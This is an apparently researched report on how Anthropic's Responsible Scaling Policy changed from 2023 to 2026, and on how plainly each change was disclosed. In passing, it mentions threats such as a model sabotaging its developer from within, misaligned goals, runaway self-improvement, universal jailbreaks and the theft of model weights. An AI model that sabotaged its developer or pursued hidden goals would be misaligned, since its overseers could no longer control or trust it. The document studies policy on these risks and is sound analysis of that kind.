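Anthropic had rejected very similar reasoning a year earlier. In a footnote on how to measure a model's danger, it refused to count other companies' models as part of the existing risk, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic set out the new rule in footnote 18 but didn't disclose, there or in the changelog, that it replaced a narrower one. In the blog post, Anthropic wrote, "As before, we maintain our core commitment", meaning its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The change belongs at level 4. OpenAI drew much more criticism for its competitor clause in April 2025, although it included the clause in its announcement and promised to stay more protective than the rival, a promise missing from Anthropic's footnote.

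Stein-Perlman thought the idea behind the footnote was fine but the reasoning incomplete. A developer that stays behind the leaders can argue that it adds little risk. A developer that wants to win the race because it trusts itself more than its rivals needs a different argument, since it may add a lot of risk in the hope of reducing the total. Stein-Perlman also wanted Anthropic to give a serious warning if it used the footnote, for example by stating how many deaths a year it expected to cause.

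*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal post about the 2026 rewrite, says the policy "always had language" warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. The policy has had such language only since version 2.0. Version 1.0 had only the emergency clause, and a rival's weaker safeguards alone would not have met its conditions.

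Anthropic had also promised in version 1.0 that "any updates will be noted and reflected in this document" before they took effect, which might mean only that it would publish the new text first. In version 2.0 it promised more clearly to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log", but it described the list in that version's changelog as "the most notable changes".

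## Anthropic, March and May 2025: two updates the company called minor

Anthropic revised its RSP twice in the spring of 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. It called both revisions minor on its policy page. In version 2.1, effective March 31, it dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 and the tests for it before training an ASL-3 model. In version 2.2, effective May 14, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic disclosed both changes, but it stated the first plainly only in the changelog at the end of the policy. When Opus 4 came out on May 22, critics who had missed that entry accused Anthropic of more than it had done.

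### The promise to define ASL-4 in advance

In 2023 nobody could write sensible rules for models several generations ahead, so Anthropic defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in version 1.0. It made what it called an iterative commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on. That way it would always have rules for its next model.

The promise is most detailed in the list of things Anthropic had to do before training an ASL-3 model, which included developing "a definition of ASL-4 capabilities along with warning sign evaluation protocols". Once a model triggered the ASL-3 tests, Anthropic could not train it further until it had done this work.

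A warning-sign evaluation is a test meant to trigger before a model becomes dangerous, early enough for the developer to pause training. Anthropic planned to design its tests for misuse in three steps. It would work out how a catastrophe might happen, then which ability would make one much more likely, and then which measurable results would suggest that a model has that ability or will gain it with further scaling.

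Much of the value of such a test comes from choosing it before anyone knows the result. Suppose a developer decides in January that a model needs ASL-4 safeguards if it solves 40% of a set of pathogen-design problems, and in May its new model solves 45%. The developer can still argue that the test was too strict, but only by overruling its own earlier judgment. If it had not set the threshold in advance, it could decide what the 45% means without contradicting itself, possibly a few weeks before a planned launch.

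It is less clear whether Anthropic had also promised to define the ASL-4 safeguards by then. In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic said that "ASL-N" refers primarily to a set of safety measures, so "define ASL-4" could well include them. But the more specific passages mention only capabilities and evaluations, and another rule set a later deadline for the safeguards. Under that rule, if Anthropic found a model was close to the next level, it could not resume training until it had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.

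| Version | Commitment or statement about the next level | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Define ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign evaluations | Before training a model beyond the point where it triggers the ASL-3 tests |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "currently working on defining any further Capability Thresholds" that would require ASL-4 | None attached to the statement |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Add any thresholds for which the upgraded safeguards would be insufficient | "In parallel with upgrading a model" |

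Version 2.0 left it unclear whether the old promise still applied. The statement in the table comes from its executive summary, where Anthropic described work in progress without committing to a date for finishing it. The changelog didn't mention the old promise. Anthropic seems to have thought it still stood, though, because in March 2025 it wrote that it had decided "not to maintain" the promise. That wording would be odd if Anthropic had already dropped it five months earlier.

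### What replaced it

The new duty is in section 5 of version 2.1. When Anthropic upgrades a model to stronger safeguards, it must also add to the policy any thresholds for which those safeguards would not be enough, and check that the model is sufficiently far below them. This duty is broader than the old promise in one respect, because Anthropic must reconsider its whole list of thresholds and not just the next level. But it no longer has to set out the tests in advance, and it can do the work during the upgrade, whereas the old promise required the work before further training.

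Anthropic had by then supplied part of what the old promise called for. Version 2.1 ties two thresholds to ASL-4:

- CBRN-4 (the letters stand for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) covers a model that can substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic currently defines this as helping a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.
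- AI R&D-5 covers a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress, measured by the roughly thousandfold yearly growth in effective compute that Anthropic had already used in version 2.0.

Anthropic had still specified almost nothing about the ASL-4 safeguards. It wrote that the security standard would protect against theft by state-level adversaries, and left further information about the CBRN-4 safeguards to "a future update".

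In the changelog, Anthropic explained that its thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so a promise organized by level would add unnecessary complexity. This argument has some merit, since under version 2.1 a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher needs ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 deployment standard, so "an ASL-3 model" no longer has an obvious meaning. However, this is a reason to organize the promise by threshold, and it doesn't explain why Anthropic should stop committing to tests in advance.

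A better defence is that Anthropic had already stopped setting tests in advance for ASL-3 in version 2.0, so keeping the old method for ASL-4 alone would have been inconsistent.

It is still better to choose a test before seeing the result, and the advantage is probably greater at ASL-4, where a mistake would do more harm. Anthropic could also have published warning signs without promising never to change them. In version 2.1, it commits to describing, where possible, the test results that would show a model is no longer safe to store under ASL-2, but it makes no equivalent commitment for ASL-3.

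### Where a reader could learn of the change

Anthropic described version 2.1 on its policy page as "minor updates clarifying which Capability Thresholds would require enhanced safeguards". It listed the new weapons threshold, the split of the AI research threshold into two, and "a general commitment to reevaluate our Capability Thresholds" with each upgrade. It did not mention that this commitment replaced another one, so someone who read only the page would think that Anthropic had added a commitment without dropping any. On that wording alone, the change would belong at level 3.

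The changelog in the policy is much clearer. Anthropic wrote there that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it developed ASL-N models, and gave its reason. The change therefore belongs at level 2. The entry is easy to miss, though, because it is the last paragraph of an 18-page policy. Anthropic has also put two copies of version 2.1 online with the same changelog, but only one lists it in the table of contents.

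There seems to be no redline for version 2.1, and Anthropic had still not added one to its policy page after a further revision in July 2026. The redline for 2.2 presumably marks changes from 2.1, so it would not mark the March changelog entry, which version 2.2 reproduces. A careful reader of 2.2 could probably still find the dropped promise in that older text.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

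When Anthropic released Opus 4, it could not clearly rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards. Its policy required the safeguards in that case, even though Anthropic had not established that the model needed them.

On the same day Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI safety, accused Anthropic of breaking a promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. Samin wrote that the company had reached ASL-3 without defining ASL-4, and that it had quietly changed its policy less than two months earlier to permit this. Samin also pointed out that the policy page mentioned the new commitment but not the removal of the old one, and concluded that nobody could trust Anthropic's commitments when they conflicted with its commercial interests.

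Samin had relied partly on reporting by Obsolete, an online publication that covers AI. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. Before publication, an Anthropic spokesperson had told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 rewrite, which changed how the safety levels worked, and to the descriptions of major changes on the company's website. Neither answer helped much, because the changelog for the October rewrite doesn't mention the promise and the website's entry for March leaves out its removal. The spokesperson could have answered the charge of secrecy immediately by citing the last page of version 2.1.

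An Anthropic employee replied to Samin that the claim was false. The current policy included the ASL-4 thresholds under the names CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4. The company had tested Opus 4 for both before release and described the tests in the model's system card. After publication, Anthropic also told Obsolete that its policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4.

The employee was right about the main point but got one name wrong. AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security, and AI R&D-5 is the AI research threshold that requires ASL-4. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had made a similar mistake when version 2.1 came out, describing the AI research thresholds as ASL-4 and ASL-5. Stein-Perlman noticed Clark's mistake and wondered whether the error was in the policy itself, since the names would make more sense if AI R&D-4 triggered ASL-4. If Anthropic's own staff found the labels confusing, it is easier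 to see how an outsider could miss the thresholds.

Samin apologized and retracted the accusation, explaining that it came from skimming the policy's table of contents and seeing no mention of ASL-4. Samin now remembered the original promise as covering thresholds, not safeguards. Another commenter asked where Anthropic had defined the ASL-4 standard, and what use the thresholds were without at least an outline of it. Anthropic had barely defined the standard, but the 2023 promise probably hadn't required it to by that date.

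Obsolete corrected its article but kept its main criticism. It added Anthropic's response and noted that Anthropic discussed the change in a redline linked from the policy page. It also pointed out that the 2023 promise had covered warning-sign evaluations as well as thresholds, and that the current policy contained no such evaluations for ASL-4. A reader commented that the article should mention the changelog and the commitment that replaced the old one. The correction mentions only the redline, which is a less direct source for the same information.

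The claims that Anthropic had no thresholds for ASL-4 and that it had not disclosed the end of the promise were both false. Obsolete's point about warning-sign evaluations and Samin's remark about the policy page were correct, although the retraction covered Samin's remark too.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic would have met the old deadline for the thresholds. The company published the CBRN-4 threshold on March 31, only 52 days before it released Opus 4. Obsolete described the original promise as a condition for releasing an ASL-3 model, but it was a condition for training one, so the deadline came earlier. Outsiders don't know how far Anthropic had got with training Opus 4 by March 31.

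Obsolete had also asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update its policy at any time and pointed to its amendment process. Obsolete replied in the article that Anthropic should clearly flag any change significant enough to need the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval. But under the amendment process, the board consults the Trust on every change, however small, and doesn't need its approval.

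A better standard is Anthropic's own promise to record in the changelog every difference from the previous version, but its entry for version 2.1 listed only "key changes".

### Smaller deletions in the rules on AI research

Stein-Perlman compared versions 2.0 and 2.1 and also called the update minor, but regretted three deletions, all concerning models that can automate AI research.

In version 2.0, Anthropic expected to require a "strong affirmative case" about the risk that such a model would pursue misaligned goals, "made with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation". It promised to specify the requirements more precisely once a model reached the checkpoint for autonomy. Version 2.1 dropped that promise and the words "strong" and "accountability".

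Anthropic supplied some of the missing detail at once. For AI R&D-4, the case must identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. It must include evidence on the model's capabilities and alignment and on safeguards such as monitoring. Anthropic could reasonably say it had kept its promise early. But it did not replace the reference to accountability, which may have meant particular people would have to answer for the case.

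The third deletion concerns security. Version 2.0 required at least ASL-3 security for a model that met either half of the AI research threshold, but Anthropic expected such a model to need protection against state-level thieves, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". Version 2.1 drops that expectation for a model that does the work of an entry-level researcher, so ASL-3 security is now enough. In the case of dramatic acceleration, it makes the rule stricter by requiring at least ASL-4 security.

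On the policy page and in the changelog, Anthropic described these changes as separating the threshold into two levels and providing "additional detail on the corresponding Required Safeguards". That description is accurate but does not indicate that the company had lowered its expectations for the first level. These deletions belong at level 3.

Anthropic also left an apparent improvement out of its summary. In section 2 of version 2.1, it promises to describe the safeguards for each threshold "at minimum before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold", a sentence missing from the corresponding section of version 2.0. The promise gives Anthropic a deadline for defining the ASL-4 safeguards, and it would have been a useful answer to the commenter who asked where they were.

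### The insider footnote

Version 2.2 changed footnote 11, which limits how far ASL-3 security must protect the model weights from Anthropic's own employees.

| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic must mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Who counts as sophisticated | Not defined | Anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request time-limited access |

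The old exclusion covered highly capable employees working for a foreign government, who are rare. The new footnote defines sophistication by access rather than skill. A new engineer who can request an afternoon's access to the relevant systems counts as a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the accounts department without such access counts as a basic one. An employee who could request access but doesn't currently have it fits both definitions, though Anthropic presumably meant to exclude that person too.

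Anthropic announced the change on its policy page, quoted the old exclusion next to the new one, linked a redline and referred readers to the changelog. The change belongs at level 1. But neither the page nor the changelog includes the definition of "sophisticated", and most readers would probably picture a skilled spy.

Anthropic gave two reasons in the changelog. The first concerns the CBRN-3 threshold, where a model can help people with basic technical training make weapons. The main danger there is that many users get access to an unguarded model, which Anthropic considers more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safeguards on a wide range of questions) than through theft. The relatively few employees who might be able to steal the weights therefore add little risk. The second reason concerns AI R&D-4, where the danger is that the model sabotages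 the company from within, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticized the change on May 23, the day after the release. Greenblatt doubted that it was minor, because Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes model weights or how many employees could get access to one. If the phrase covers everyone who can work with the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface, it might include a large share of the technical staff.

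In that case, the exclusion would also weaken protection against outsiders. Organized cybercrime groups are still among the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand, and they commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that can't stop its engineers from copying the weights will have trouble stopping a criminal who is logged in as one of them. Greenblatt added that security-conscious employees often judge a company's defences by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the standard no longer requires the defences to pass that test, employees will find it harder to notice and report a failure.

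Greenblatt also disputed both of Anthropic's reasons. Someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and it could then spread widely and become more dangerous as people found better ways to draw out its abilities. A model that can replace an entry-level researcher would also help a reckless or hostile developer advance faster. Greenblatt guessed that such a model might speed up AI research by about 1.5 times.

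ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model below the ASL-4 thresholds, which are very high. Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic might not have to move to ASL-4 security until its models were speeding up AI research about fivefold. Greenblatt was fairly sympathetic to the argument about weapons but thought AI R&D-4 should probably trigger ASL-4 security.

Until March 31, Anthropic had expected to require something close to that. Under version 2.0, it expected that a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job would need protection against theft by states. Version 2.1 removed that expectation, and six weeks later version 2.2 removed the requirement to protect the same model against employees with access to the weights. Each change looks small in a summary that compares it only with the previous version, and a reader could not learn from either entry on the policy page how much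 weaker the requirement had become since October.

Greenblatt was also concerned about the timing. Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 security once it concluded that it couldn't rule out the CBRN-3 threshold for Opus 4. If it reached that conclusion before May 14, and its security then met only the standard it was about to adopt, it was in breach of its policy until the new version took effect. Greenblatt thought the late change suggested a breach but did not claim to have shown one.

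There are innocent explanations. Anthropic may have had temporary protections that met the old standard but were too burdensome to maintain. The policy allows such interim measures, such as storing the weights in an isolated, single-purpose network. Anthropic may also have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after May 14, though Greenblatt hoped it had not, because that would mean the company decided barely a week before the launch. Anthropic does not appear to have explained the timing publicly.

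Greenblatt didn't think the immediate stakes were very high, and wrote that a temporary lapse in security for Opus 4 would not be a big deal. For comparison, Greenblatt guessed that current models with no safeguards would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year. Greenblatt also thought that most other companies had worse policies, and praised Anthropic for keeping a page that clearly shows and explains changes to its policy. Without that page, outsiders would have found it much harder to make this criticism.

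One commenter defended late changes in general, arguing that a developer understands a risk better as it gets closer and may honestly conclude that its original standard was too strict. The commenter admitted that outsiders can't easily tell an honest reassessment from a convenient one, but saw this as an argument for something better than voluntary policies. Greenblatt replied that people need to see a policy in advance to press for improvements, and that a last-minute change leaves them no time. A reasonable company might occasionally weaken a rule just as it comes into force, but others should by default think somewhat worse of it, particularly if it doesn't explain the change well.

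The commenter was fairly sympathetic to this and suggested that developers allow a public comment period, even a short one, before a change takes effect. Anthropic's rule requires it only to publish the new text beforehand, so an hour's notice would be enough.

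## Anthropic, 2026: the withdrawn pause commitment and the updates that followed

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on February 24, 2026. The new version, 3.0, dropped a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which would have required Anthropic to stop if they fell short. Anthropic explained its reasons in a long blog post but didn't state plainly that the promise was gone. It has since made four smaller revisions. Three of them changed a capability threshold, and the company's policy page doesn't make clear whether the new thresholds are easier or harder to reach.

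### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has one column for the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and another for those it thinks every leading developer should adopt. Anthropic promises to argue for the industry recommendations but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference matters most for the most dangerous models. If a model could significantly help an expert-backed team make a new kind of bioweapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. The standard in the industry column is higher: security at roughly SL4, a level defined by the research organization RAND that should stop theft by states. Under version 2.1, Anthropic itself had to provide ASL-4 safeguards at the comparable threshold, CBRN-4. GovAI stresses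 that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, so the change concerns what it must do as its models become more dangerous.

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the overall risk from Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

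### What the four texts said

| Text | Wording on the old commitment |
|---|---|
| Version 2.2, May 2025 | A "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards |
| Version 3.0, introduction | The previous policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same" |
| Version 3.0, changelog | "a comprehensive rewrite of our RSP", with a link to the announcement |
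| Announcement of version 3.0 | "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable" |

The old wording comes from the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). A reader who remembered it could infer from the announcement that something had been removed. Anthropic recalled in the announcement that it had wanted the RSP to make safeguards a requirement for launching and training models, and admitted that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. But it never used the word "pause", and it presented the change as separating the company's plans from its recommendations to others. Based on the announcement's wording alone, the change would belong at level 3.

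The introduction to version 3.0 is clearer. In it, Anthropic wrote that its approach "represents a change from our previous RSP", described the old commitment and explained why it would no longer bind itself unilaterally. That puts the withdrawal at level 2, though even this passage mentions pausing only as something a hypothetical developer might do.

The changelog is the least informative of the four texts. Anthropic had promised since 2024 to record the differences between versions there, and renewed the promise in version 3.0, but the entry for that version doesn't record any. It refers readers to the blog post, which offers "some of the thinking behind the changes". Version 3.0's changelog mentions the old commitment only in the entry for October 2024, where Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

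GovAI described the change more directly, writing in the summary of its analysis that Anthropic had "dropped its pause commitment". Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, was almost as plain in a detailed personal post. According to GovAI, he called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause "the biggest change of RSP v3", which someone who read only the official announcement would not have learned.

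The old promise to stop was more than implied, however, because a company that commits not to train a model unless its safeguards are adequate has committed to stop when they aren't.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic was much more open about its reasons than about the resulting change. Its announcement described a "zone of ambiguity" in which the company could show neither that a model had crossed a threshold nor that it hadn't. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.

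Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous evidence was unlikely to persuade them. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company seemed unable to achieve the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5, the security level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible".

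Anthropic's central argument in the policy is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Footnote 18 of the old policy had contained an exception for that situation since version 2.0. The argument therefore explains why Anthropic wanted an exception, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to remove the general rule.

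GovAI offers a better defence of the withdrawal. It considers whether Anthropic should have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. GovAI prefers the last option, because using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. It also reports the worry that expensive safeguards had given the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

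Version 3.0 doesn't remove the first of these incentives. Anthropic may still justify a model partly by comparing it with its rivals' models. But if that comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The report must also describe the competition and Anthropic's efforts to encourage regulation. The announcement left out these real checks on such arguments, though mentioning them could have helped Anthropic.

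GovAI's first reaction to the rewrite was "rather negative", and although it later came to see the rewrite more favourably, it kept some of its concerns. A pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic considered the danger serious. GovAI expects that a report that calls the risk unacceptably high but defends the release anyway would get much less attention.

### The conditions in Appendix A

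Some duties to delay survive in Appendix A of Anthropic's version 3.0, but they depend on what competitors do.

| Scenario | Conditions | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
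| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or about to develop one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable frontier models, as far as it can tell, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can |
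| General upleveling | Anthropic has "strong evidence" that a competitor's safeguard is a significant improvement on its own, and could adopt it at comparable or lower effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying anything |

In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant able to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. For now, Anthropic would judge this by whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Appendix A never requires a delay for models below that level.

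Even above that level, neither of the first two scenarios covers the most worrying case. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and only one of the rivals can show that its model is safe. The first scenario doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead, and the second doesn't apply because it requires good evidence about every competitor with such a model. Anthropic might have to adopt the safer rival's cheaper safeguards, but it could continue developing its own model while doing so.

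Another weakness of the first scenario is that delaying development is likely to use up Anthropic's lead, and the duty to delay ends once Anthropic no longer thinks that lead is significant. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

The announcement, the changelog entry and the policy page's entry for February 24 don't mention Appendix A, so a reader could learn these conditions only from the policy itself. The new competitor provisions therefore belong at level 4. Even specialists may not have covered them fully at first, since GovAI updated its analysis three weeks later to add information about the promise to match competitors' safeguards.

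### Whether the old commitment depended on rivals

Karnofsky claims in his post that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. Anthropic's introduction to version 3.0 describes the old policy as applying "without regard to" what others did, which is nearly the opposite. GovAI calls footnote 18 an "escape clause" and concludes that it made all the commitments "conditional in principle". It also reports that others think the commitment was stronger than people now suggest.

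"Always" is wrong about version 1.0, which had only the emergency clause. But the broader exception had been in place since October 2024, so "without regard to" is too strong for the version Anthropic was replacing.

Under footnote 18, however, the safeguards remained compulsory until Anthropic decided to use the exception, acknowledged the overall risk and took its case to the US government. Version 3.0 reverses the default. Anthropic now needs clear or strong evidence about its rivals before it has a duty to delay, and if it can't tell what they are doing, it may continue. GovAI makes a similar point about the starting level of protection, which used to be high with an option to lower it and is now lower with conditions for raising it. (OpenAI's competitor clause works like Anthropic's old footnote.)

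The dispute also shows that incomplete summaries can reduce trust in a developer. GovAI writes that Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment was binding and didn't correct that impression, and that some people trust the company less as a result. Anthropic had left the broader exception out of both summaries in October 2024, and people who believed those summaries had good reason to feel misled 16 months later.

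### Other losses in the rewrite

Under version 2.2, Anthropic still had to produce an "affirmative case" about misaligned goals once a model crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold at which it could replace an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than the company liked.

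Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Neither the announcement nor the changelog mentions this, which puts the change at level 4. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and the new policy requires Risk Reports to cover sabotage. Removing the threshold ended Anthropic's duty to show, at a particular point, that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In the new policy, the equivalent "strong argument" is a recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee.

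GovAI noticed that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the risk categories, and had also removed references to cyber operations, without any explanation. These changes also belong at level 4. Cyber operations had been only a subject for investigation since 2024, so Anthropic dropped little that was enforceable. But SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that by August the company had built Mythos Preview, a model that could automatically identify severe software vulnerabilities. Version 3.4 of the policy still has no cyber threshold.

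### The AI research threshold, revised twice

Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, but it did for all four later updates. On April 2, it described version 3.1 on its policy page as containing two minor updates that did not "significantly change the substance of the policy". One of them gave a "clearer definition" of the AI research threshold.

The test in version 3.0 was whether a model could compress two years of past progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve. That is a harder test, because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make AI improve twice as fast.

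Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled that question, but it also added a second way to cross the threshold. Models now cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The policy also stopped using 2018 to 2024 as a fixed baseline for comparison, and instead uses the progress Anthropic would expect now if AI contributed little to the research.

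The new comparison can make a large difference. Under version 2.0, Anthropic put two years of past progress at roughly a thousandfold growth in effective compute. In a footnote to version 3.1, it gives an illustrative example in which progress without AI's help would be ninefold a year. Two years at that rate is 81-fold growth, so a model that helped Anthropic achieve that much growth in one year could cross the threshold. The new test is easier to meet than the old one if other sources of progress have slowed, and harder if they have sped up.

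Overall, version 3.1 probably made the threshold easier to reach and the policy therefore stricter. Anthropic mentioned neither the second route nor the new comparison on its policy page. In the changelog, it said it had made no significant changes to the substance, then acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold without specifying them. The change belongs at level 3.

By contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, raised the threshold. Anthropic must now also measure the doubling against the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If that progress was 30-fold a year, and Anthropic would now expect only ninefold without AI, version 3.1 would have required 81-fold growth (9 × 9), but version 3.4 requires 900-fold (30 × 30). Anthropic must also find that the trend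 "seems likely to lead" to further acceleration, whereas before it only had to find that the trend could.

On its policy page, Anthropic wrote only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". It explained the change much better in the changelog. There, Anthropic says it "would not" consider the threshold crossed if AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may just continue. The change belongs at level 2.

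This threshold also defines "highly capable", so raising it means fewer models can trigger the duties to delay in Appendix A or the automatic requirement for outside review. Neither summary mentions this effect. A redline would not mark those passages, because their wording hardly changed.

### The weapons threshold in version 3.3

On May 26, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and again explained that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern".

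| Element | Before version 3.3 | After version 3.3 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "significantly help threat actors" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | Harder to reach |
| Possible damage | "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 | Easier to reach |
| Team using the model | For example, moderately resourced and backed by experts | Well resourced, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Probably slightly easier |
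| Point of comparison | None stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Firmer |

A model crosses the new threshold only if it lets the team carry out the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it, without the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, that it would otherwise have had to recruit. A model that halved the team's development time without replacing the specialist would probably have crossed the old threshold if the weapon was terrible enough, but it doesn't cross the new one. A model that fully replaced the specialist for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 crosses only the new threshold.

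Models are likely to give partial help before they can replace a leading specialist, so the revision probably made the threshold harder to reach in practice. Readers can't learn of either effect from the summaries, so the change is at level 3. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on both revised thresholds, but readers had to wait eleven weeks for the one on weapons.

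Crossing this threshold has smaller consequences than it would have had under the old policy, which required ASL-4 safeguards. Now Anthropic must mainly extend protections like those it already has and give policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats early.

### Smaller edits

As of November 2026, version 3.4 was the latest on Anthropic's policy page. The other notable edits between 3.0 and 3.4 mostly concern Risk Reports.

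| Version | Edit | Effect on Anthropic's duties | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Reports need internal feedback, but no longer from "separate" reviewers | Weaker | 3 |
| 3.1 | New test for which internal models a report must cover | Mostly weaker | 4 |
| 3.2 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stronger | 1 |
| 3.4 | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, receive the fully unredacted report | Weaker | 1 |
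| 3.4 | A report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Slightly weaker | 1 |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public report | Stronger | 1 |

The edit at level 4 changed which internal models a report must cover. In version 3.0, a report had to cover an internal model that posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. In version 3.1, the risks must go beyond those of any model covered by an earlier report. If the February report had covered an unreleased model, a similar one built in June could be left out of the next report, even if it was more dangerous than any public model. Models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research must still be covered regardless. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid repeating an analysis, but the summaries cover the edit only with a reference to small changes of style and clarity.

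By version 3.4, Anthropic had narrowed the rule again, so that only risks from misalignment or automated research could trigger an internal model's inclusion in a report. Chemical and biological risks no longer count for this purpose. Anthropic did not mention this change in its changelog entries for versions 3.2 to 3.4.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap in use

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers, which block dangerous content, had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. The company also downgraded a verdict from its February report. SC Media noted that it had raised another risk rating from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from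 the safeguards it has described, and the unflattering disclosure about the classifiers suggests that this requirement is having some effect.

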